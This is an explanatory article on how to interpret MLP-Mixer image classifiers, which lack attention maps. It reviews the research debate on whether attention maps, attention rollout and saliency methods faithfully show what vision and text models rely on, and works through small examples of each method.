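# Explaining MLP-Mixer models, which have no attention maps to inspect

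## What is an MLP-Mixer, and what does explaining it require?

MLP-Mixer is a neural network for classifying images, which a team at Google introduced in 2021. It is named after the multilayer perceptron (MLP), an old and simple building block that multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, then multiplies by a second matrix. Image classifiers of the time used more elaborate operations. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, while Transformers use attention, which computes for each image how strongly every part should draw on every other part. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) showed in *MLP-Mixer* that a classifier can do without both and lose little accuracy. Their largest model, first trained on 300 million images from a private Google collection, reached 87.94% on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-category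 benchmark. The largest Vision Transformer trained on the same collection reached 88.55%. The gap was wider when ImageNet was the only training data, with the base-sized models reaching 76.44% and 79.67% respectively.

Attention produces a table of numbers for every image. People overlay that table on the image as a heatmap and read it as a record of which parts the network used. A Mixer produces no such table, so explaining its decisions requires a different method.

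### One image through Mixer-B/16

Mixer-B/16 is the base-sized model with patches 16 pixels wide. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix, shared by all patches, turns these values into a vector of 768 numbers called the patch's token. The two figures of 768 match only by coincidence at this model size. The tokens form a table **X** with 196 rows, one per patch, and 768 columns. Each column is called a channel and holds one coordinate of every patch's token.

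Twelve layers then rewrite this table without changing its size. Each layer has two parts. The token-mixing MLP takes one column at a time, expands its 196 numbers to 384 and brings them back to 196, using the same weights for all 768 channels. The channel-mixing MLP takes one row at a time, expands its 768 numbers to 3,072 and brings them back to 768, using the same weights for all 196 patches. Leaving out the constants that the network adds after each matrix, a layer computes

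$$\mathbf{U}_{*,i} = \mathbf{X}_{*,i} + \mathbf{W}_2\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{X})_{*,i}\big) \quad \text{for each channel } i,$$

$$\mathbf{Y}_{j,*} = \mathbf{U}_{j,*} + \mathbf{W}_4\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{U})_{j,*}\big) \quad \text{for each patch } j.$$

**U** is the table after token mixing, and **Y** is the table passed to the next layer. The leading terms, **X** in the first line and **U** in the second, are skip connections. Each MLP adds a correction to its input, so a patch's content carries forward even where the MLP contributes nothing.

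LayerNorm puts each token on a common scale by subtracting the mean of the token's 768 numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift to each channel. The curve σ is the GELU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined it in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below x. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged (3 becomes 2.996), large negative ones shrink to almost nothing (−3 becomes −0.004), and the curve bends smoothly in between.

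Until the very end of the network, patches exchange information only in the token-mixing MLPs, which take the place of attention. Each of these MLPs has 2 × 196 × 384 = 150,528 weights. Across the twelve layers, that comes to about 1.8 million, or 3% of the model's 59 million. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried giving every channel its own token-mixing weights and saw no noticeable improvement.

After the twelfth layer the network applies LayerNorm once more and averages the 196 tokens into a single vector of 768 numbers. A linear classifier, which is one more matrix, turns this vector into a score for each category.

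### The table that attention leaves behind

The Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts up the image in the same way and also alternates two kinds of sub-layer. One of the two is an MLP that works on each token separately, much like the Mixer's channel-mixing MLP. The other is self-attention. From each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors obtained with learned matrices. It compares every query **q** with every key **k** and forms

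$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\big), \qquad \text{output} = A\mathbf{v},$$

where D_h is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax makes every entry positive and every row sum to one. If the row for patch 5 has 0.3 in the column for patch 90, then patch 90's value vector enters patch 5's update with a weight of 0.3. The table A is the attention map. One such computation is a head, and the base-sized Vision Transformer runs twelve heads in each of twelve layers, so a single image yields 144 maps that anyone can print.

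A Mixer's mixing weights, **W**₁ and **W**₂, are learned during training and then stay the same for every image. In the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) make this one of the main contrasts with attention, which aggregates information dynamically, while token mixing does so statically. Researchers can print the Mixer's matrices, and several have, but the matrices are the same whether the image shows a dog or a bus.

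Because a GELU sits between the two matrices, multiplying them together doesn't give a fixed 196-by-196 table of what each patch passes to the others. Suppose a hidden unit adds the values of patches 5 and 90, each with a weight of one. If patch 90 holds 0, raising patch 5 from 0 to 1 raises the unit's output by 0.84. If patch 90 holds −3, the same change lowers the output by about 0.04. How much patch 5 contributes therefore depends on the rest of the image. The flow of information between patches in a Mixer varies from image to image, as it does in a Transformer, but no step of the computation outputs it explicitly.

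MLP-Mixer also lacks a class token, which the Vision Transformer adds to its 196 patch tokens. The class token starts as a learned vector and belongs to no patch. Because the classifier uses only this token's final state, its row in an attention map is the natural one to look at. The row's 196 weights, one per patch, form a 14-by-14 heatmap. Researchers have widely used the last layer's row for its simplicity, according to *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026), although by that depth each token already contains information from other patches. The heatmaps in the original Vision Transformer paper also start from the class token, but they combine all layers through attention rollout, which multiplies the maps together.

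A Mixer averages its final tokens before classifying, so it has no class token and no privileged row. Since the average and the classifier are both linear, a category's score splits exactly into 196 parts, one per final token. But those tokens have been through twelve rounds of mixing, so the part for position 5 need not come from patch 5 of the image.

A model can lose attention or the class token without losing the other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their Transformer worked about equally well with average pooling instead of a class token, once they had adjusted the learning rate. Swin, a later Transformer that computes attention inside small windows, also uses pooling. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) compares heatmap methods but omits attention rollout for Swin, because Swin has neither a class token nor attention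 maps that connect the whole image. The familiar attention heatmap is therefore unavailable even for some models that use attention.

Two related models appeared in the same month as the Mixer. *ResMLP* (Touvron, Bojanowski, Caron and colleagues, 2021) mixes patches with a single matrix and no nonlinearity, and replaces LayerNorm with a learned rescaling that does not depend on the image. gMLP, introduced in *Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021), splits the channels into two halves, mixes one half across patches using the same matrix for every image, and multiplies the other half by the result, element by element. The largest gMLP in that paper scored 81.6% on ImageNet without extra data, against 81.8% for a well-tuned Transformer of similar size. *VeloxNet* (2026) uses gMLP's gating step in a small classifier for embedded devices.

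### What counts as a good explanation

An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a given output. An attribution drawn over an image is called a saliency map. Attention maps often serve as attributions, but many attribution methods don't need attention. Some use the network's gradients, and others remove part of the image and measure how the output changes.

A saliency map can look convincing without showing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to images. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does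 not match the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having no explanation. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since someone who already understood the model would not need one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make a similar point with a photograph of a car. If the classifier relied on the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but comparing it with a human-drawn box around the car would mark it as a failure.

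Their alternative is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored parts of the image first and records the model's probability for its chosen category as more of the image disappears. If the scores are faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the probability curve indicates more faithful scores.

Suppose an image has only four patches, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. One attribution ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, B, A. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

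| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Order D, C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

We compute the area by joining the points with straight lines and running the horizontal axis from 0 to 1, so each patch removed is a step of 0.25. For the top row, the area is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.265. The top ranking scores much better, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to label where the dog is.

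One weakness of the test is that it treats the parts of an image as if each contributed separately. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind heatmap explanations in general, and do not endorse it. If patches A and B each showed an ear, and one ear were enough for the model, removing A alone would barely change the probability, so A would look unimportant.

Removing a token from a Mixer also requires choosing what to put in its place. A Vision Transformer accepts sequences of any length, so one can drop a token, but a Mixer's **W**₁ takes exactly 196 numbers, so something has to fill the gap. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an edited image may mislead the classifier. For example, an oval of pixels on a blank canvas may pass for a balloon. Blurring avoids hard edges, but a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings, so they used a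 constant value in their deletion test.

Jia and colleagues measured how much the choice of fill can matter, using images of defects in semiconductor wafers. With zeros as the fill, a small Vision Transformer explained by attention rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, while three other networks explained by a gradient method had areas between 0.432 and 0.525. With blur as the fill, the order reversed. None of the four networks was a Mixer, but the problem is not specific to them. A deletion score depends on the model, the explanation method and the fill, so comparing scores across papers that used different fills is close to meaningless.

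### Three questions about the same image

Someone who asks for an explanation of a classification may want to know one of several things. They may want to know which parts of the input mattered, which attributions estimate and the deletion test checks. They may want to know what a unit, meaning a single neuron or channel studied by itself, detects. A unit might respond to fur in every photograph that contains any and still have no influence on whether the model's output is "dog" or "cat". Or they may want to know how information moved between patches, such as whether information from the patch with the ear reached the patch with the nose, and in which layer.

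An attention map shows how information moves between patches within one head of one layer. Much of its appeal is that it also seems to show which patches mattered, but a patch can receive a large weight and carry nothing that the classifier goes on to use. For a Mixer, which patches mattered and how information moved between them are separate questions from the start. The first is no harder to answer than for a Transformer, because any method that only needs to run the network on altered images works unchanged. For the second, a Mixer produces no attention weights that can be displayed directly.

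The lack of an attention map is arguably a real loss. A Transformer computes attention weights for every image and uses them to make its prediction, while a Mixer's user must build a substitute and justify the choices behind it. Liu, Li and colleagues wrote in their 2021 survey of MLP-based vision models that interpretability "stands far behind".

The other answer is that attention maps were never a sound explanation, and that a Mixer only makes this obvious. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers had called attention inherently interpretable, and reply that this claim should be tested the same way as any other explanation method. If attention maps do no better on those tests than methods that work on any network, then lacking them makes it little harder to explain which inputs mattered to a Mixer's prediction. It could still make it harder to explain how information moves between patches,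 which a deletion test does not measure.

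## Did attention maps show what a Transformer used?

Attention maps showed only part of what a Transformer used. An attention map accurately records the weights that one head used in one layer, but it is a much weaker guide to which parts of the image decided the prediction, which is what people usually want to know. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how weak it is, first for text models and later for image models. A Mixer has no attention maps to test, so all the evidence comes from Transformers and, in the early studies, from recurrent networks with a single attention layer.

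Because tokens in deep layers already mix information from many patches, attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original patches.

### How rollout works

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout for text, and it carries over to images unchanged. It needs only the attention maps from one run of the network. In each layer, average the maps of all heads into a single table A. Then mix that table half-and-half with the identity matrix I, which represents the skip connection:

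$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I$$

Last, multiply the mixed tables together, with later layers on the left:

$$R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

The entry in row i and column j of R estimates how much of input token j reaches output token i. For a Vision Transformer, the heatmap comes from the class token's row of R.

Take a network with two tokens and two layers, whose averaged maps are

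$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mixing each with the identity gives

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.725 & 0.275 \\ 0.235 & 0.765 \end{pmatrix}.$$

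Input token 1 can reach output token 1 by two routes. It can stay at position 1 throughout, which contributes 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or pass through position 2, which contributes 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The sum is 0.725. The same calculation for input token 2 gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275. The second layer's raw map alone shows an even split of 0.5 and 0.5.

The example also shows why rollout maps tend to blur. In each mixed table, the two entries of the first column differ by 0.7. In the product, they differ by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. After twelve layers like these, the difference would be about 0.014, so both output tokens would appear to draw on the inputs in nearly the same proportions.

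Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer Transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker, ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout.

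Rollout did far worse on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Its correlation with the gradients of the output was 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention. The closest comparison on the small model is rollout's agreement with gradients there, which was 0.54. Most of rollout's apparent success therefore disappeared on the more realistic model. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

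Their alternative, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input to the output. It agreed somewhat better with gradients on the small model (0.61), but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only the attention weights. In each head, however, the weights multiply value vectors, which vary in length. A token with a large weight and a tiny value vector therefore contributes almost nothing.

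Suppose for simplicity that the score for "dog" is the sum of what the two tokens carry, weighted by the rollout row (0.725, 0.275). If token 1 carries 0.1 and token 2 carries −2, their contributions are about 0.07 and −0.55. Token 2 has the smaller weight, but it lowers the score by more than seven times as much as token 1 raises it. Rollout can't show that a token lowers the score, because attention weights are never negative.

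The row is also the same for every category. The tokens might contribute quite different amounts to "cat" than to "dog", but a user who asked why the model rejected "cat" would get the same heatmap as one who asked why it chose "dog".

The MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of each layer's weights in the base-sized Vision Transformer, are missing too. They don't move information between patches, but they can amplify or erase the information attention moves. The even split between attention and the skip connection is also an assumption. In a real network, either may be much larger, and the ratio can vary between layers and tokens.

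Recent users of rollout tend to make narrower claims for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a mathematical study of the matrix product, uses "influence" to mean what the rollout matrix encodes, not an exact description of how the hidden states evolve. Jia and colleagues chose rollout for their wafer-defect study because it stays closest to the matrices the Transformer uses to route information, though they accept that it is not specific to a category.

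### The dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and substantially different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations mainly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer that weights the hidden states, one per word, before classification.

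They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and around 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews from IMDb, τ averaged 0.37. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Comparing attention with the effect of deleting each word gave similar results, but gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better on nearly all the datasets.

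The second test changed the attention weights and held the rest of the network fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and shuffling them at random moved the output by a median of only 0.006. The test also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output. It found a set that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, although a heatmap of either set would look like an explanation.

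Attention agreed much more closely with gradients in a simpler network that processes each word without its context, with agreement on IMDb rising from 0.37 to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suggest that the problem comes from the BiLSTM's hidden states, each of which can carry information from every word in the text. A weight on the state at "waste" is therefore not quite a weight on the word itself. A Vision Transformer mixes its patches again in every layer, so the same problem should arise there, probably more severely, though Jain and Wallace did not test one.

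Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the agreement results convincing but objected to the altered weights. They argued that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, so weights that someone swaps in by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any existing model. They also held that an explanation need not be the only one. The model could still have used "waste" even if "was" would have served equally well.

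They first checked whether these networks needed attention at all by training versions with uniform weights and comparing F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. If a network hardly needs its attention weights, shuffling them can't reveal much about attention in general. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. In a task based on hospital records, the weights for patients without diabetes varied a good deal from run to run, which makes large differences in the altered weights less striking.

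Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. On IMDb, one of these models reached an F1 of 0.905, and its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, where the maximum is 0.69. So the critics are still right that a trained model can reach the same predictions with very different attention.

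But when a simple network without context had to combine its words using the original model's weights, it scored 0.905 on IMDb, compared with 0.863 using uniform weights and 0.700 using the adversary's. The adversary's weights also did worse for diabetes (0.503, compared with 0.753 for the original weights), although the two sets did equally well on records of anemia patients.

This is good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because weights that help a second network don't show how the first one reached its answer. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) gives the defenders some support, reporting that the same adversarial training failed to produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In such tasks attention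 links two texts and probably has more influence on the answer. Failing to find an adversary doesn't prove that none exists, but it suggests that the early results depended heavily on the choice of task.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs mattered to a prediction. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose, and they typically follow the whole computation from input to output. An attention map covers one point in that computation, where the tokens have already mixed. Researchers had even been using gradients to evaluate attention, when they could have used the gradients themselves as explanations, with only one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also cite evidence from machine translation, where people first used attention maps to inspect a model, that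 saliency methods match words to their translations better than attention does.

Their argument is limited to that user and that purpose. They consider the role of attention inside a model a good research topic, and they grant that saliency methods have faults, including unreliable results and scores that don't show how inputs interact. The case for switching therefore depends on whether saliency methods are more faithful than attention on the models people use.

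### Saliency methods struggled too

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that earlier tests had mostly ignored whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. Their test removes the token with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence rises or falls. A positive score counts as a violation if the model becomes more confident without the token.

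The study tested nine explanation methods on VisualBERT and LXMERT, Transformers that answer questions about images, so the tokens were words and image regions. It averaged results over three ways of removing a token to reduce the influence of any one of them. The second column of results gives the average loss of confidence after removing between 5% and 50% of the tokens, starting with those scored highest.

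| Method, on Transformers | Violation rate (lower is better) | Loss of confidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Attention rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.501 | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.212 | 0.318 |

Raw attention and rollout were barely better than random scores on direction. Raw attention carried some information about which tokens mattered (second column), and rollout carried less. This reverses the ranking from Abnar and Zuidema's small model, so rollout isn't reliably better than the last layer's map.

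Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it, was one of the alternatives to attention that Bastings and Filippova described. On Transformers, its violation rate was higher than that of random scores. On simpler recurrent and convolutional models with attention, the kind in the original dispute, its rate was only 0.121, against 0.309 for raw attention. The advice to replace attention with saliency therefore worked well on those models but poorly on Transformers. Liu and colleagues also found that violations generally rose as they added layers.

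Multiplying attention weights by their gradients gave by far the best results. The gradient supplies the sign that attention weights lack and makes the scores specific to an answer. In a separate comparison on visual question answering, the violation rate was 0.40 for attention alone, 0.27 with only the sign of the gradient added, and 0.06 with the full gradient. A Mixer can't use this method directly because it has no attention weights.

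### Tests on Vision Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet images that had outlines of the main object. One classifier was convolutional and seven were varieties of Vision Transformer. Rollout applied to only one of the seven, the original base-sized Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches, because the other six have no class token.

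Rollout was the most stable method on that model, but its maps were nearly flat, and a nearly flat map hardly changes whatever happens to the image. Its sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, was 0.090, against 0.186 for the next best method and 1.939 for Grad-CAM, a common method that weights a late layer's features by their gradients. Rollout's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM. A random pixel would fall inside about 61% of the time, because the boxes are large.

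A map that misses the object isn't necessarily unfaithful, as Petsiuk and colleagues' road example shows. Nishankar and colleagues also computed a faithfulness estimate, which measures how well a map's scores match the changes in output as parts of the image are removed. Rollout got −0.120, the lowest of the 13 methods on that model. RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image, was highest at 0.089, followed by occlusion at 0.079. RISE and occlusion both work on any classifier, including Mixers.

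These last figures deserve little weight. The same method could get a positive estimate on one network and a negative one on another. After correction for multiple tests, the estimate did not clearly distinguish between the eleven methods that ran on all eight networks, and rollout was not one of them. A second faithfulness measure in the benchmark produced only noise.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, report a better score for rollout on the same kind of model. They removed the 196 patches one at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A random ordering would average zero, and rollout scored 0.27 on ImageNet, so its ranking contained information about which patches mattered. This result is the more convincing of the two because the procedure is close to the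 standard deletion test and gave much larger differences between methods.

Rollout was still the worst of the four methods they compared. The best was their own, BiCAM, which scored 0.38. It multiplies attention weights by value vectors and gradients in the last eight of twelve layers, and keeps negative contributions. The gap was much wider on photographs containing objects from two categories, where rollout scored 0.15 and BiCAM 0.46 on one dataset, and 0.18 and 0.44 on another. One would expect this because rollout ignores the category, so for a photograph of an elephant and a zebra it gives the same map for "tusker" and "zebra". BiCAM marks the elephant as evidence for "tusker" and the zebra as evidence against it, and the pattern reverses for "zebra".

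Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, defend attention maps by changing how rollout combines them. They argue that averaging the heads lets flat, uninformative ones dilute the rest. Their method multiplies the maps across layers separately for each head, keeps only weights well above that head's mean, and then adds up what remains, giving more influence to heads with a high peak. A variant multiplies the maps by gradients to make them specific to a category.

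Filtering alone brought small gains. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the deletion area fell from 0.345 with plain rollout to 0.323. On a set of everyday scenes, it fell from 0.324 to 0.323. Adding gradients lowered the area further for the buildings, to 0.282, but barely changed it for the scenes (0.321).

Filtering had a larger effect on how well the maps agreed with people. Ayyar and colleagues compared the maps with records of where viewers looked or pointed, and filtering raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.45 on the buildings and from 0.55 to 0.60 on the scenes. This correlation measures plausibility, which they count as a goal in its own right, but it provides little evidence of what the model used. Multiplying head 3 of one layer by head 3 of the next also assumes that the two correspond, but the numbering is arbitrary and the network combines the outputs of all heads before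 passing them on.

### Bright patches with nothing in them

Attention maps of Vision Transformers often contain bright spots on empty background, such as a patch of sky. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to a few tokens with unusually long vectors. The tokens appear mostly where the image has little content, and the network reuses them for internal computation. Overwriting them loses little information, because neighbouring patches contain nearly the same content.

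Researchers call such tokens attention sinks when the rest of the network gives them excessive weight. Language models have them too. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, a 2025 study, reviews earlier findings, including evidence that very large activations in Vision Transformers act as a constant bias for the attention layers. A token like that can receive a large weight in every image without carrying information about any of them.

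A bright spot on the sky therefore correctly shows that the network reads from that token, but it is misleading as an attribution because the token no longer represents the sky. Rollout can recover part of what the token collected from other patches. However, at every layer its identity term passes at least half of the token's share back to the token's own position, as though the token still contained only the original patch.

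Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the model's input. These tokens belong to no patch and give the network somewhere else to do this work. Models trained with registers had smoother attention maps and did better at tasks such as labelling every part of an image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining. It identifies the neurons that create the long vectors and edits their activations to move these outliers out of the image patches.

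It is less clear how general the problem is. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines it across different architectures and defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model. Every model therefore has outliers, so what matters is how much they differ from the other tokens.

Registers remove a known error from attention heatmaps, and the cleaner maps are easier to believe. But the weights still omit value vectors, the sign of each patch's contribution and the category it affects, and readers can't see these omissions in a smooth map.

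### The best case for attention

The network computes attention weights in an ordinary run and uses them to produce its prediction. Unlike deletion and Integrated Gradients, they require no choice of fill or baseline. Ayyar and colleagues measured 0.011 seconds per image for rollout and 0.09 for AttnLRP, a recent method that passes relevance backwards through the network.

The early experiments may also have been an unfair test of attention maps. Uniform attention worked almost as well as trained attention in several of the text classifiers because a BiLSTM had already moved information between words before the attention layer. A Vision Transformer can move information between patches only through attention until its output. Bastings and Filippova note that a translation model, which depends on attention similarly, gets substantially worse with uniform weights. If a patch receives almost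 no weight from any other token, in any head of any layer, very little information from it can reach the class token unless its value vectors are enormous. Low attention throughout the network is therefore fairly good evidence that a patch did not matter, even if high attention is poor evidence that it did.

Defenders can add that the measures used to judge attention are also in doubt. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as ground truth, and Input × Gradient later did worse than random scores on Transformers. The best-scoring methods in Liu and colleagues' tests and in Su and Luo's both use attention weights. The weights are also the natural place to start for researchers who want to know how information moved, especially since they can edit or switch off individual heads and see what changes.

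This evidence strongly supports using attention as one component of an explanation, but it gives much less support to the heatmaps people publish, which show the attention weights alone. In both of those comparisons, plain rollout performed clearly worse than methods that added gradients. For finding the important patches, a Mixer's main disadvantage is that it has no attention weights to combine with gradients.

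## Can a substitute attention map be computed for a Mixer?

A substitute attention map can be computed for a Mixer in more than one way. Simple algebra turns each token-mixing MLP into a patch-to-patch matrix that changes with the image, and gradients can measure how strongly one token depends on another. The resulting tables look like attention maps, but a Mixer yields hundreds of them per layer, and the two methods can disagree about whether one patch raised or lowered another's value. The evidence for such maps in Mixers is mostly pictures of learned weights and one small experiment on synthetic data. The larger tests of faithfulness come from other networks without attention.

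### Pictures of the learned weights

The token-mixing weights are the easiest thing to inspect. In Mixer-B/16, each of the 384 hidden units in a token-mixing MLP has 196 incoming weights, one per patch, which can be shown as a 14-by-14 image. Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted these images for the first three layers of a model trained on Google's private image collection. Some units used the whole image and others a smaller region. Many came in pairs of opposite phase, where one unit has positive weights roughly where the other has negative ones. The researchers could not identify any structure in deeper layers.

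The model learned its local units from data, because nothing in the architecture marks two patches as neighbours. When Tolstikhin and colleagues shuffled the patches of every image in the same way, the Mixer learned just as well as before. The pictures also depend on the training recipe, because models trained on ImageNet saw heavily altered versions of each image, which strongly changed the structure of their units.

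ResMLP is easier to inspect because a single 196-by-196 matrix mixes the patches in each layer. Touvron and colleagues mention this as one advantage of leaving out the nonlinearity. Each row of the matrix holds the weights that one patch gives to every patch. In the early layers of a 24-layer model, the rows looked like convolution filters, since each patch drew on nearby patches and the pattern shifted with the patch. In many layers, the pattern also stretched along the patch's row and column of the grid. In the last seven layers, the weights spiked at the patch itself and were spread diffusely over the rest.

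A convolution reuses one filter everywhere, but token-mixing weights are tied to positions, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of MLP-based vision models, so ResMLP had to learn its shifted copies separately for each patch. An experiment by Touvron and colleagues supports the resemblance. They retrained a 12-layer ResMLP with a 3-by-3 filter for each channel in place of the token-mixing matrix, and its ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.3%. With no mixing between patches, accuracy fell to 56.5%.

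These pictures describe the model but can't explain an individual prediction, because the weights are the same for every image. Multiplying ResMLP's matrices across all 24 layers, as attention rollout does with attention maps, would still give the same heatmap for every image. Images differ in what their patches contain and in what the channel-mixing MLPs do with that content, and the pictures don't show either.

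### A matrix for one image

A Mixer's mixing does vary with the image, because of the GELU between its two token-mixing matrices. Let **x** be the 196 values of one channel after LayerNorm. The hidden units receive **z** = **W**₁**x**. Since GELU(z) = zΦ(z), the GELU multiplies each hidden unit's input by a gate, Φ(z), which lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out the added constants, called biases, we can collect the gates in a diagonal matrix and write

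$$\mathbf{W}_2\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{\mathbf{W}_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\Phi(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{W}_1}_{M(\mathbf{x})}\;\mathbf{x}.$$

M(**x**) is the effective mixing matrix. Its entry in row j and column k is the weight of patch k's value in the update of patch j. The matrix changes from image to image only because the gates do.

The idea is older than Mixers. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) recovered the matrix that applies to one input by tracking which linear piece each hidden unit was using. This works exactly for networks with ReLU, a simpler curve that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so every gate is either 0 or 1. *SpecXAI* (2023) writes a whole ReLU network as a product of weight matrices with on/off diagonal matrices between them.

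A case with two patches and ReLU shows how the matrix changes. Let

$$\mathbf{W}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{W}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the patches hold (2, 1), the hidden units receive 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3. Both are positive, so both gates are 1. If the patches hold (1, 2), the hidden units receive −1 and 3, and the first gate is 0. The two effective mixing matrices are

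$$M(2,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M(1,2) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the first input, the update of patch 1 is patch 1's value minus patch 2's. For the second input, both patches have zero weight in that update. With a GELU, the first gate is 0.84 for the first input and 0.16 for the second, so the change is less abrupt and the top rows become (0.84, −0.84) and (0.16, −0.16).

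LayerNorm is one of two parts of a real Mixer that don't fit this formula, because its standard deviations depend on the image. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) improves gradient-based attributions by treating certain quantities as constants once the network has computed them, including LayerNorm's standard deviation, the GELU's gates and, in a Transformer, the attention weights. With these held fixed, the output splits exactly into contributions from the inputs and from the biases. In this treatment, a Mixer's gates take the place of a Transformer's attention weights.

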